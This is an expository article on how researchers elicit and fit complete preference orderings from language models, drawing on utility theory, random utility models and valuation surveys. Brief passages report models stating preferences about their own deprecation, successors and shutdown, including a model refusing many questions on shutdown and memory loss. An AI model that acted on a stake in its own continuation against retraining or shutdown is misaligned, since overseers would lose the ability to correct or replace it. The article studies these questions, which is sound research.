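# Eliciting complete preference orderings from AI systems over distant or unfamiliar outcomes

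## What a complete preference ordering is, and how a language model is asked for one

A preference ordering ranks outcomes from best to worst for one agent, such as a person, firm or machine. It is complete when it ranks every outcome under consideration, allowing ties. Economists have built theories of choice on such orderings since the early twentieth century. Survey researchers construct them from questionnaires to learn how people value goods that have no market price, such as clean air or the survival of a rare bird. More recently, AI researchers have applied these methods to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which generate replies by computing what text is likely to come next.

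Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran one of the larger exercises of this kind in *Utility Engineering*, a study led from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. They described 500 outcomes and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The outcomes included "You receive a kayak", a 10 percent fall in global poverty, an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth, and Japanese citizenship for a selection of AIs. The researchers computed a ranking for each model from its answers and concluded that large models have value systems of their own. Other researchers doubt this because the answers change with the format of the question. The dispute is about whether the models had these rankings before anyone asked or the questions produced them.

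### Preferences, orderings and utilities

An *outcome* is a described state of the world that a respondent evaluates. Take three of them:

- **A**: Historians recover 1,000 lost ancient books.
- **A+**: Historians recover 1,010 lost ancient books.
- **B**: A dying coral reef survives.

A+ is slightly better than A. B is good in a different way, and many people would have trouble placing it.

A *preference relation* records how an agent ranks outcomes two at a time. x ≻ y means that the agent prefers x to y, and x ~ y means that it is indifferent between them, finding them equally good. Preferences are *complete* if, for every two outcomes, x ≻ y or y ≻ x or x ~ y. They are *transitive* if an agent that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The same must hold if the agent is indifferent in one of the first two comparisons, so x ≻ y and y ~ z still give x ≻ z.

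When both conditions hold over a finite list, a *utility function* can assign each outcome x a number U(x) so that U(x) > U(y) exactly when x ≻ y. Only the order of these numbers is meaningful, so assigning 1, 2 and 3 to A, A+ and B describes the same preferences as assigning 1, 2 and 900. Interpreting the gaps between the numbers requires further data, typically choices between gambles. If an agent maximises expected utility, those choices determine the numbers once a zero and a unit are chosen, a result of von Neumann and Morgenstern that *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) restates.

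Completeness is a stronger requirement than it seems. If A+ ≻ A, a complete ordering has exactly five places for B: above A+, level with A+, between the two, level with A, or below A. An agent with complete preferences that prefers neither A nor B must therefore be indifferent between them (A ~ B), and A+ ≻ B follows by transitivity. But many people who prefer neither A nor B would still not prefer A+ to B when A+ adds only ten more books, so they are not indifferent between A and B. Economists call this check the small improvement test. For these people A and B are *incomparable*, meaning that they prefer neither and the two are not equally good. Their ranking is a *partial ordering*, which is transitive but leaves some pairs unranked.

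Any partial ordering can be extended to a complete one that keeps all its judgements. *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) cites this theorem, which is due to Szpilrajn. If someone's only firm judgement about A+, A and B is that A+ ≻ A, her ordering has five such extensions, one for each place B could go, counting ties. So the existence of a complete ranking that agrees with everything she would stand by is no evidence that she had that ranking.

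Nishimura and Ok's model of choice describes an agent by two relations. The first contains the rankings the agent is sure of. It is transitive but may be incomplete, and nobody can observe it. The second contains what the agent picks when someone presents two options. It is complete because the agent gives an answer for every pair, but it may contain cycles. The model requires that an agent that picks x over y, and is sure that y is better than z, also picks x over z. If the model is right, any agent that has to choose will give a full table of answers, no matter how much of its sure ranking is missing.

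The table is also large. A list of n outcomes has n(n−1)/2 pairs, so three outcomes make 3 pairs and 500 make 124,750. Ten answers per pair would take about 1.25 million queries for 500 outcomes. A sorting procedure could rank 500 items in roughly 4,000 comparisons, but only by assuming transitivity, which is one of the properties the researchers want to test. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) forces a choice on every pair of its items. Mazeika and colleagues query a selection of pairs and use a random utility model, which gives each outcome a score plus noise, to infer the rest. The scores rank every pair, including those the language model was never asked about.

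### Kinds of preference data

Researchers infer a *stated preference* from answers to questions about hypothetical options, and a *revealed preference* from choices that have consequences or are made inside a task or scenario. A family that drives three hours to a beach reveals something about how much it values the beach, whatever it might tell an interviewer. The distinction is less sharp for language models. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) elicits stated preferences by asking models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy in the abstract. It elicits revealed preferences by giving the same models 3,000 written dilemmas and recording which value each choice favours. The choices in these dilemmas affect nobody, and both kinds of data are replies to text that differ in how much of a situation the text describes. The outcome rankings of Mazeika and colleagues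 are stated preferences.

Researchers can also ask either which of two outcomes a respondent prefers (a *pairwise comparison*) or for an amount (a *valuation*). The amount can be the most the respondent would give up to obtain an outcome (*willingness to pay*), or how many units of one good are worth one unit of another (an *exchange rate*). Someone who values the reef at 1,005 recovered books has placed B between A and A+ with a single answer. A survey of 500 outcomes therefore needs 500 valuations, while comparing every pair would take 124,750 answers. But valuations presuppose more than comparisons do, because a respondent who finds reefs and books incomparable can still pick one under pressure but can't honestly give a number.

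### Putting the question to a language model

Mazeika and colleagues ask the model "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", list two descriptions of the state of the world under the labels "A" and "B", and tell it to respond with one letter only. (These labels mark positions in the prompt and are unrelated to the outcomes A and B above.) A question that allows only these two answers is called a *forced choice*.

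When a language model is asked which of two options it prefers, it computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At 0, the software always picks the most likely text, and at 1.0 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Mazeika and colleagues mostly ran each prompt ten times at 1.0. Each query is run with no memory of the others, which is impossible in a survey of people. The researchers also swapped the order of the two options and pooled the results, because some models tend to choose one letter regardless of which option it labels.

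Suppose the books come first and the model answers "A" in eight draws of ten. With the reef first, it answers "A" in six of ten, so the books win four. Over both orders the books have won 12 of 20, and the researcher records a probability of 0.6 that the model prefers the books. This is weak evidence on its own, because a fair coin lands heads at least 12 times in 20 about one time in four. The pooled figure also does not show that the model answered "A" 14 times in 20. Researchers with access to the model's internal probabilities can read choice probabilities from them directly instead of drawing repeated answers, as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* does.

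The measures used for completeness differ from its definition. As a proxy for completeness, Mazeika and colleagues measure how decisively and consistently a model chooses between two outcomes when they vary how the pair is presented, and they find that larger models are more decisive. But an agent that is indifferent between all 500 outcomes has complete preferences by their definition, and it would score at the bottom of this measure. The *completeness index* in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* is the probability that the model replies with one of the options offered. A model could get the highest score on this index even if it found all the outcomes incomparable. A high score on either measure therefore doesn't establish that the underlying ranking has no gaps.

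A model can also give consistent answers without expressing a preference. *Multiple latent orderings* uses forced choices about jokes and moral dilemmas, but also about the populations of American cities and the half-lives of atoms. A model can produce an excellent ordering of the cities or atoms, but that ordering is a set of factual judgements. In the moral dilemmas, the model selects the person to sacrifice, and the researchers record that person as the "winner". Readers therefore need the wording of the question to know what a ranking represents.

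Training also shapes the probabilities from which the answers come. Developers first train a model on a vast body of text and then train it further towards the behaviour they want. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes this later stage as aimed at an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document that the company calls Claude's constitution. Training can also target preference answers themselves. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly with one model and trained a smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the assembly's choices. On questions not used in that training, the smaller model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. A sentence in the prompt can also change a model's answers for the length of a conversation. When the team told a model that it was a particular American politician, it gave a ranking to match. The simulated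 Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and at 0.13 with the simulated Donald Trump.

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) compares two models that share the weights from the first stage of training and differ only in later training. Their rankings of 15 outcomes correlated at 0.05, which suggests that later training mostly determines how a model ranks outcomes. Hung treats the result as tentative because one of the models gave usable answers to only 37.1 percent of the questions, and a ranking that is mostly noise would not correlate with any other ranking.

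An ordering produced by training may still be the model's own, since people's preferences have causes too. The more practical worry is that a developer could train the model's answers to preference questions without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

### What a forced answer can hide

The model answers with a letter, and the researcher records a win for the outcome that letter labels. At least three situations other than a preference or a tie can produce the same answer.

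*Incomparability* is the case of the books and the reef. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) collects evidence of its effects on people, who hesitate, contradict themselves and report anguish or low confidence when forced to compare options. The paper objects to recording a choice made in conflict as if it were decisive. For language models, the evidence comes from offering them more answers. Mahajan and colleagues added "Equal Preference" and "Depends" to the abstract comparisons of values, and across 24 models between 48.2 and 100 percent of answers were one of these two. A "Depends" answer may indicate incomparability, but it may also mean only that the question left out too much.

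A *protest answer* rejects the question or its terms. For example, a householder asked in a survey what she would pay to have a polluted river cleaned may write zero because she thinks the factory should pay, even if she values the river. The AI counterpart is a refusal to answer. When Hung questioned eight models about shutdown, memory loss and similar outcomes, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4 percent of the time, and no other model refused more than 1.3 percent of the time. Refusals can be counted, but an objection goes unrecorded when the respondent picks an option just to be done with the question.

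The third situation is an *absent preference*, where the respondent answers but had no evaluation to report. A passer-by may well name one of two moons he has never heard of when asked which should get the next space probe. In a language model, the likely sign is choosing the same label regardless of which outcome it is attached to. On pairs where they showed no clear preference, GPT-4o often chose "A" in both orders and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference. We would expect the same pattern from a system with no evaluation to express, and pooling the two orders gives a probability of one half in either case.

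### What the ordering is for

A complete preference ordering is mainly useful for prediction. Developers would like to know in advance what a system would pursue with less supervision, in situations they cannot stage. If a system's preferences over 500 outcomes are complete and transitive, one number per outcome is enough to predict its choice from any selection of them, including selections it has never faced. If it also maximises expected utility, the numbers can be used to predict its choices between gambles over those outcomes. As a first check, Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a Boston museum. The largest models named the option ranked highest in their elicited ordering more than 60 percent of the time. The ordering therefore predicts answers to another kind of question, though imperfectly, and the test used only hypothetical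 questions.

The other use is deciding how to treat the system, in case its preferences matter morally. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to interview each model when it deprecates it (schedules it for withdrawal) and to document any preferences the model has about the development and deployment of future models. It does not commit to act on those preferences. Anthropic promises only to preserve the transcripts, although Hung writes that it will publish the answers.

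Anthropic has since acted on one such preference. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model, which was retired on January 5, 2026, expressed an interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside conversations with users. The interviewers suggested a blog and the model agreed, so the form of the wish came from the interviewers. Anthropic calls such interviews an imperfect way to elicit preferences, because the context and the model's trust in the company can bias the replies.

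A company doesn't need a model's preference ordering to grant a single request that is easy to grant. It needs one when requests compete, for instance if a model asks both to stay publicly available and to have a say in the design of its successor, and the company can grant only one. A forced choice between the two would produce an answer even if the model had no ranking of them, and the company would then be acting on a preference it had created by asking.

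## How forced choices between pairs become a ranking

A survey of 500 outcomes produces many thousands of answers, some of which contradict each other. A model asked the same question twenty times may pick the recovered books over the reef twelve times and the reef over the books eight times. It may also pick the books over the reef, the reef over a kayak, and the kayak over the books. Researchers turn these answers into a ranking by fitting a random utility model, which assumes that every outcome has a score, that noise changes the scores in each comparison, and that the respondent picks the outcome with the higher score after the noise is added. A computer searches for the scores that best match the recorded answers.

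### Thurstone's model

Mazeika and colleagues use a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927. In this model, an outcome's utility varies between comparisons, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The mean is the outcome's score, and sorting the outcomes by their means gives the ranking. The variance measures how much the respondent's evaluation of that outcome fluctuates.

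To choose between x and y, the respondent draws one value from each curve and takes the outcome with the higher value. If the draws are independent, the difference between them also follows a bell curve, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). Outcome x wins whenever the difference is positive, which happens with probability

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) ≈ 0.84.

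Suppose that all variances are 1, that the books beat the reef with probability 0.6, and that the reef beats the kayak with probability 0.8. Since Φ(0.253) = 0.6, the books' score must exceed the reef's by 0.253 × √2, or 0.36. Since Φ(0.842) = 0.8, the reef's score must exceed the kayak's by 0.842 × √2, or 1.19. The books' score is therefore 1.55 higher than the kayak's, and the model predicts that the books would beat the kayak with probability Φ(1.55/√2) ≈ 0.86, even without a direct comparison. If a direct comparison is then made and the kayak wins half the time, no set of scores with these variances matches all three results, so the fitted scores can only approximate them. Mazeika and colleagues use the overall quality of the fit to measure how coherent the preferences are.

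The gap between two scores reflects how reliably one outcome is chosen over the other, which need not match how much better it is. Someone who takes $10 over $9 every time produces a very large gap from a small difference in value. Reliability also depends on the variances, so if the reef's variance rises from 1 to 7, the books' chance of being chosen drops from 0.6 to 0.55, although neither score has changed. No combination of scores and variances can represent two outcomes as unranked, because any two scores are either equal or one is higher. The model therefore produces a complete ranking whatever the answers are.

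### The Bradley–Terry model and the conditional logit

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described a variant in 1952 that is easier to compute by hand. Each outcome has a score θ, and

P(x ≻ y) = e^θ(x) / (e^θ(x) + e^θ(y))

Under this formula, the odds multiply along a chain. The books beat the reef at odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and the reef beats the kayak at odds of 4. The books should then beat the kayak at odds of 1.5 × 4 = 6, a probability of 6/7 or about 0.86, which is nearly the same as Thurstone's result. A more important difference is that the standard Bradley–Terry model has no separate variance for each outcome.

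Language models already use a formula of this shape. Before a model emits a piece of text, called a *token*, it computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the logits u into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ)

where τ is the temperature and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* shows that this rule is exactly a conditional logit, the random utility model that the economist Daniel McFadden introduced in the early 1970s. Sampling a token this way is equivalent to adding random noise to each logit, scaled by the temperature, and taking the token with the highest total. (The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve.) Between the labels "A" and "B", the odds of "A" are exp((u(A) − u(B))/τ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with logits as scores. A logit gap of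 0.405 gives "A" a probability of 0.6 at a temperature of 1 and 0.69 at a temperature of 0.5. Economists who study people have to estimate such scores from choices. With an open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, researchers can read them directly.

The equivalence is a mathematical identity that would hold even if the prompt asked the model to pick one of two nonsense words, so it isn't evidence that the model prefers anything. The logits also belong to the labels in one prompt. To rank outcomes, a researcher must also assume that the logit gap in each prompt equals the gap between two outcome scores, and that the books keep the same score whether the alternative is a reef or a kayak.

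The paper makes the same point about transitivity. Within one prompt the logits are transitive by construction, so the test is whether choices across separate prompts fit one ordering. In its experiments, language models chose between investment portfolios described by expected return and risk, and their choices were always or almost always transitive. But adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others could shift the odds between those two, which would not happen if each portfolio had a fixed score. The ordering was therefore fairly stable, but the strength of preference was not. Portfolios that differ in two numbers are also easier to compare than books and reefs.

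### How coherent the fitted rankings were

Mazeika and colleagues fitted Thurstone's model to the forced choices described earlier, which came from 23 language models dating from 2023 and 2024. These include GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2, along with open-weight models of up to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Newer systems have long since replaced all of them at the frontier. The researchers ordered the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, to look for trends.

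The procedure chooses pairs adaptively. It starts with a random set of comparisons in which every outcome appears equally often, and fits a first set of scores. It then queries pairs whose scores are close and whose outcomes have few comparisons so far, and refits. For the same number of queries, this predicted the models' choices better than picking pairs at random. Researchers can also add the fitted model's own confident predictions to the data as if they were answers, and fit once more. This last step assumes that the preferences are coherent and adds data that fit that assumption, so a study that uses it should test the ranking only on real answers.

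The team sampled sets of three outcomes and computed the probability of a cycle, such as books over reef, reef over kayak, and kayak over books. For the largest models, it was below 1 percent. A respondent who flipped a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 25 percent of triads, because two of the eight possible patterns are cyclic, so the models' answers are far from random. But a low cycle rate also partly reflects decisiveness, meaning how little the answers vary from draw to draw. A respondent who has a perfect ranking but follows it with only 90 percent probability in each comparison would produce a cycle in 9 percent of triads, given one answer per pair.

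The larger the model, the more accurately the fitted scores predicted choices that were not used to fit them.

Lotteries are a harder test, because the fitting doesn't force a lottery's score to equal the average score of its prizes, weighted by probability. The researchers asked for preferences over lotteries such as a 50 percent chance of $100 and a 50 percent chance of nothing, then compared each lottery's score with that average. The difference was smaller in larger models, including for events whose probabilities the model had to estimate itself. For example, the score for a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 came close to the weighted average over individual candidates. This is some reason to think that the sizes of the gaps between scores are meaningful, not just their order, which matters because the paper later uses the scores to compute exchange rates.

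The team also built 20 small scenarios in which one state makes another more likely. Larger models scored the earlier states roughly as if they valued them for the later states they made likelier. This pattern disappeared when the team substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work lowering the chance of a promotion.

The most direct evidence on whether a ranking exists before anyone asks for a comparison comes from the models' internals. The researchers trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that predict a quantity from a model's internal activations, to predict each outcome's mean and variance while the model read only that outcome's description. In larger models, the probes were nearly as accurate as the fitted scores. So the information that determines an outcome's rank is already present when the model reads about that outcome alone. It is unclear what kind of information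 this is, because a probe trained on the model's answers will find whatever feature drives them, and that could be an evaluation of the outcome or merely an association with pleasant words.

Larger models also ranked the outcomes more similarly to one another, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training text. Models would converge this way whether they had absorbed the same values or the same knowledge of what people usually call better.

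### Decisiveness as a measure of completeness

Mazeika and colleagues' definitions allow for an agent that does not decide between some pairs of outcomes, which they call "preferential gaps". Their method cannot detect these gaps, because every pair it queries gets a win rate. A pair lacks a win rate only if it was not queried, which depends on the query budget and not on the model.

They measured decisiveness instead, and the paper interprets its rise with scale as "a form of emerging completeness". It also concedes that decisive answers could be "merely random arrangements".

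Low cycle rates are some evidence that the preferences aren't random, since setting the preference for each pair at random would produce many cycles. But they don't rule out an arbitrary ordering. A program that always picks the outcome whose description comes first alphabetically is perfectly decisive and never produces a cycle, and a fitted ranking would predict its choices almost without error.

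A respondent can also choose decisively between options they find incomparable. For example, a foundation officer who finds reefs and books incomparable might follow a house rule that nature projects go first. She would choose the reefs immediately every time, and the survey would record a strong preference. Repeating the question would only make that preference seem stronger.

Larger models less often choose the same letter in both orders, which also explains at least part of the upward trend. Choosing the same letter both times pulls the pooled win rate to one half, so measured decisiveness rises as the habit becomes rarer, even if the number of outcomes the model can really compare stays the same.

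### What held-out accuracy shows

Thurstone's model fits a mean and a variance for each outcome, so a list of 500 outcomes requires 1,000 adjustable numbers. A model that flexible can fit some noise. Researchers therefore leave some comparisons out of the fitting and check how often the language model picked the outcome with the higher mean in those comparisons. This share is called the *held-out accuracy*, and random guessing would give 50 percent.

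*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus. It used four lists of outcomes. Three contained numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth contained policy proposals. Held-out accuracy averaged 0.944 over the 28 combinations of model and list and ranged from 0.889 to 1.000. One number per outcome summarises these answers well, and numbers estimated from some pairs predict the choices in others. The coherence that Mazeika and colleagues reported therefore extends beyond the models of 2023 and 2024.

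A score of 0.944 is less impressive if the pairs are easy to predict. On the three lists of lives saved, picking the larger number would presumably predict many of the choices. The policy list has no such shortcut, and its average was the lowest, though still high at 0.921. The score also counts each prediction as right or wrong and ignores its strength. If the fitted model gives the books a 51 percent chance and they win 19 times in 20, the prediction counts as fully correct.

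A held-out pair is unseen only as a pair. Both outcomes appear in other comparisons, from which the fit has learned their scores, so the test doesn't show that the ranking extends to outcomes outside the list. The held-out questions also use the same wording as the rest. High accuracy means that a model answers this kind of question consistently, but it doesn't show how the model behaves elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman found that promising a model its highly ranked outcomes did not make it write better essays or translations.

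Held-out accuracy also cannot detect missing comparisons, because the held-out answers are forced choices too. If someone fills the gaps in her ranking by applying one consistent rule, as the foundation officer does with her house rule, a fitted ranking will predict her answers as well as it predicts those of a person with complete preferences.

### One ordering or several

A single ranking treats every contradiction in the answers as noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests the alternative that the answers come from several orderings, each of them consistent. Voting theorists have known for centuries that such a mixture can produce cycles. Suppose a model answers from one of three orderings, each a third of the time:

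- books ≻ reef ≻ kayak
- reef ≻ kayak ≻ books
- kayak ≻ books ≻ reef

The books then beat the reef, the reef beats the kayak, and the kayak beats the books, each two times in three. The pooled answers form a cycle even though each ordering is transitive.

The researchers tested seven open-weight models on four lists of 50 items each: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and half-lives. The dilemmas, about which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, come from the Moral Machine, an earlier experiment on human volunteers. They presented each pair in four wordings and both orders, with randomly chosen letters as labels.

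They tested for a single ordering using *strong stochastic transitivity*. Under this condition, if x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, then x must beat z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. They measured how far the answers fell short of this on average, and compared the shortfall with that in 1,000 simulated datasets where one ordering plus noise produced the choices. The real shortfall was larger in nearly every case, and it persisted when they looked at one wording and one order at a time. The typical shortfall beyond what noise would explain varied widely: it was 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities and about 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

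The paper takes this condition to apply to all random utility models, including Thurstone's, but that is right only if every outcome has the same amount of noise. Suppose three outcomes have means of 2, 0 and −1 and variances of 1, 1 and 15. The top one beats the middle one 92 percent of the time, and the middle one beats the bottom one 60 percent of the time. The condition requires the top one to beat the bottom one at least 92 percent of the time, but Thurstone's formula gives only 77 percent. The condition fails even though the means put the outcomes in a single order. Mazeika and colleagues let each outcome have its own variance, so violations of this kind do not refute their rankings.

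A single Thurstone ranking can't produce a cycle of preferences except through sampling error. With independent noise, the outcome with the higher mean utility wins more than half the time, whatever the variances, so the majority choices follow the order of the means. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did produce a cycle. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

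The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry orderings. In the mixture model, each answer begins with a draw of one ordering k, with probability π(k). The answer then follows that ordering's scores, except that with probability α(k) it is a coin flip:

P(x ≻ y) = Σ π(k) × [ α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) × P(x ≻ y under ordering k) ]

The paper leaves out a fifth of the pairs at a time and compares their predicted and actual win rates, using the average squared error. The mixture matched or beat a single ordering in most cases. The gains, which are plotted but not given as numbers in the text, were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for cities and jokes. Part of the gain may come from unequal noise, because the comparison did not include a single ordering with a separate variance for each item.

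*Multiple latent orderings* also estimates how many orderings it takes to describe each model's choices. The count is 1 when one ordering has all the weight and 2 when two share it equally. On the moral dilemmas, it ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The highest counts may be unreliable, because the fit allowed only five orderings, and in trials on artificial data it recovered up to four well but did worse with five. A high count also did not guarantee better prediction. OLMo 3 7B had a count of 4.86 for the cities, one of the lists where the mixture improved prediction little or not at all.

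The extra orderings may reflect confusion about facts rather than rival values. DeepSeek-R1 14B was confused in this way about the populations of 50 cities, placing Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in the dominant one. On the moral dilemmas, some orderings look like ethical positions. In the human data, one that spares children and pregnant women accounted for 59 percent of the weight, and one that spares doctors and executives for 26 percent. Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering, which correlated at 0.68 with the first of these. But the statistics look alike whether a model has plural values or muddled beliefs, and the researchers claim only that models behave as if they were drawing from a mixture of orderings. The mixture could plausibly be literal for a model that reasons in writing before it answers, since each sampled response follows a different chain of reasoning, and different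 chains may favour different standards. A model that answers immediately computes one set of probabilities per prompt, with no earlier step in which the standard could vary.

The held-out accuracy of 0.944 is consistent with this. It measures only how often the model correctly predicts which outcome wins more often, and a dominant ordering can do that for nearly every pair even when its predicted win rates are inaccurate. The mixture makes those predicted rates more accurate. The lists also differ, since comparing numbers of lives saved involves fewer conflicting standards than choosing between two strangers.

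How much a single ranking loses therefore depends on the model and the subject. It loses little for Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas. On the same dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B's fitted orderings have nearly equal weight, so a single ranking averages them and may match none of them. A developer could still use that ranking to predict how a thousand answers will split, but it would be a poor guide to any one decision.

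## How valuation surveys put outcomes on one scale

The gaps between fitted scores do not necessarily show how much better one outcome is than another, so survey economists ask what a respondent would give up to get each outcome. The answers put all the outcomes on a single scale, including those that nobody compared directly.

### Contingent valuation

A *contingent valuation* survey describes a market that doesn't exist and asks people what they would do in it. The resulting value is contingent on how the researchers set up that market. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson and Hanemann, 2005) traces the idea to the economist Howard Bowen. He suggested in 1943 that polls could value goods people can't buy individually, such as a beautiful landscape, if the questions worked like a vote. Paul Samuelson objected in 1954 that people would have a selfish reason to lie. Someone who expects to pay according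 to her answer would benefit from understating what the landscape is worth to her.

Suppose researchers want to value the coral reef from the earlier examples. They first describe the state of the reef, what will happen if nobody acts, and what a rescue programme would do. They then specify a payment method, such as a one-off tax that every household pays if the programme goes ahead. Finally, they ask respondents whether they would vote for the programme in a referendum if it cost their household a certain amount, such as $20. They randomly vary the price between respondents. They also ask follow-up questions to check whether people understood the scenario and to help identify protest answers.

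Fixing the price partly answers Samuelson's objection. If a respondent believes that her vote might count and that she would really have to pay, she does best by voting yes exactly when the programme is worth at least that price to her. A language model has no household and pays no tax, so it lacks this reason to answer honestly.

The details of the scenario affect the result because, as Carson and Hanemann point out, respondents value a programme that provides the good, not the good alone. A person who loves the reef may vote against a programme run by an agency she distrusts.

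Valuation surveys became an issue in court after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. US law allowed governments to claim damages for harm to natural resources, and much of the loss fell on people who would never visit that coast but cared about its condition. Market data don't capture this *existence value*, so the claims depended on surveys. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which was writing the rules for these claims, convened a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. In 1993 the panel accepted carefully conducted surveys as a starting point for assessing damages and recommended referendum questions and conservative estimates. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), which applies stated-preference economics to the evaluation of language models, cites the panel's report.

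### From votes to an estimate

Suppose the reef survey produces these results:

| Price per household | Share voting yes | Share who would pay this price but not the next one up |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 80% | 20% |
| $20 | 60% | 30% |
| $40 | 30% | 20% |
| $80 | 10% | 10% (no higher price offered) |

A majority of households votes for the programme at $20 and only a minority at $40, so the median household values it at somewhere between $20 and $40.

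For a cautious estimate of the mean, the researchers value the programme for each household at the highest listed price it would agree to pay. The fifth of households that refuse even $10 count as zero. The mean is then 0.2 × $10 + 0.3 × $20 + 0.2 × $40 + 0.1 × $80, or $24 per household. A million households would value the programme at $24 million or more.

The upper end is much less certain. If every household below the top tenth would pay as much as the next price up, those households would contribute $34 to the mean. The survey sets no upper limit on the top tenth's contribution, because nobody offered them a price they refused. If they would pay $500 each on average, the mean could be as high as $84. Fitting a smooth curve to the votes gives a single figure, but the estimate of what the top tenth would pay then depends on the shape of the curve.

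In this survey, each respondent votes once, so a yes at $20 shows only that the reef is worth at least that much to her. Someone who cannot compare a reef with $40 still votes yes or no unless she can abstain.

### Choice experiments

In a *discrete choice experiment*, respondents choose among several alternatives that differ in the same few attributes, one of which is the cost. One programme might save half the reef for $20 and another 80 percent of it for $40. The third alternative is usually to opt out, with no programme and no payment.

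Researchers then fit a conditional logit, the random utility model introduced earlier, with each alternative's score as a weighted sum of its attributes:

U = β(reef) × share of reef saved + β(cost) × cost

If ten percentage points of reef add 0.4 to the score and each dollar subtracts 0.05, ten points of reef are worth 0.4/0.05 = $8. If respondents answer more randomly, both weights shrink by the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same. Unlike raw score gaps, a price from a choice experiment therefore doesn't change with the amount of noise.

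Without the opt-out, a respondent who would pay for neither programme must still pick one. Her choices then show how she weighs the reef against money, but not whether she would spend anything. Including the opt-out lets researchers estimate what a whole programme is worth to her. However, she may also opt out because she finds the comparison too hard or objects to paying, so opting out does not always mean that she values the programmes little.

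*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) applies this method to language models. The fitted weights generally explained the choices of larger models better. Smaller models often showed strong order effects or made choices that the attributes explained poorly. The estimated prices varied widely between models and across paraphrases of the prompts. This isn't very surprising, because a person's weight on cost reflects what else she could buy with the money, and a model has no budget.

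### Why prices leave no gaps

Any two sums of money can be compared. If a survey puts the value of the reef at $24 and the recovered books at $31, the books rank higher, even if every respondent found reefs and books incomparable. The ranking is complete and transitive because the ordering of dollar amounts is.

Incomparability can still show up if the researchers ask for both a buying price and a selling price. Suppose a respondent would pay up to $20 to save the reef and would accept $60 or more to let it die, but has no settled view between those amounts. For the books, her range is $30 to $50. A survey that records only buying prices would rank the books above the reef ($30 to $20), while one that records only selling prices would rank the reef above the books ($60 to $50). Each survey produces a complete ranking, but her ranges overlap and so don't support either one.

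The small improvement test works with money too: if she is torn between the reef and $40, she is probably still torn at $41.

### The gap between buying and selling prices

Economists call the least a person would take to give something up her *willingness to accept*, and have long known that it tends to exceed her willingness to pay. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes this *endowment effect* as the gap between the two prices for the same asset, and notes that psychologists have proposed several causes. Incomparability is one of several things that would produce such a gap. It would do so if people buy only when they are sure the good is worth more than the price, and sell only when they are sure it is worth less.

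The best-known rival explanation for the gap between buying and selling prices is loss aversion. Someone for whom losses weigh twice as much as gains might pay $5 for a mug and want $10 to part with it, while having a definite preference in each situation. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) names ownership as the other main cause, since people may value a thing more because it is theirs. Income matters too, because a pensioner can't pay more than she has but can demand any sum. A gap is also consistent with standard theory when a good has no close substitute, since it may take a great deal of money to make up for a lost reef. Some sellers ask for more out of bargaining habit, and others name an absurd price because they reject the idea of selling.

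One way to separate these explanations is to offer people either the good or a sum of money when they own neither. Loss aversion and attachment should then have little effect, while incomparability should leave people just as torn. The economists Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler tried this with coffee mugs, and people choosing between a mug and money valued the mugs much more like buyers than like sellers. For mugs, ownership seems to explain most of the gap between buyers' and sellers' valuations. But mugs are easy to price, so the result may not carry over to reefs.

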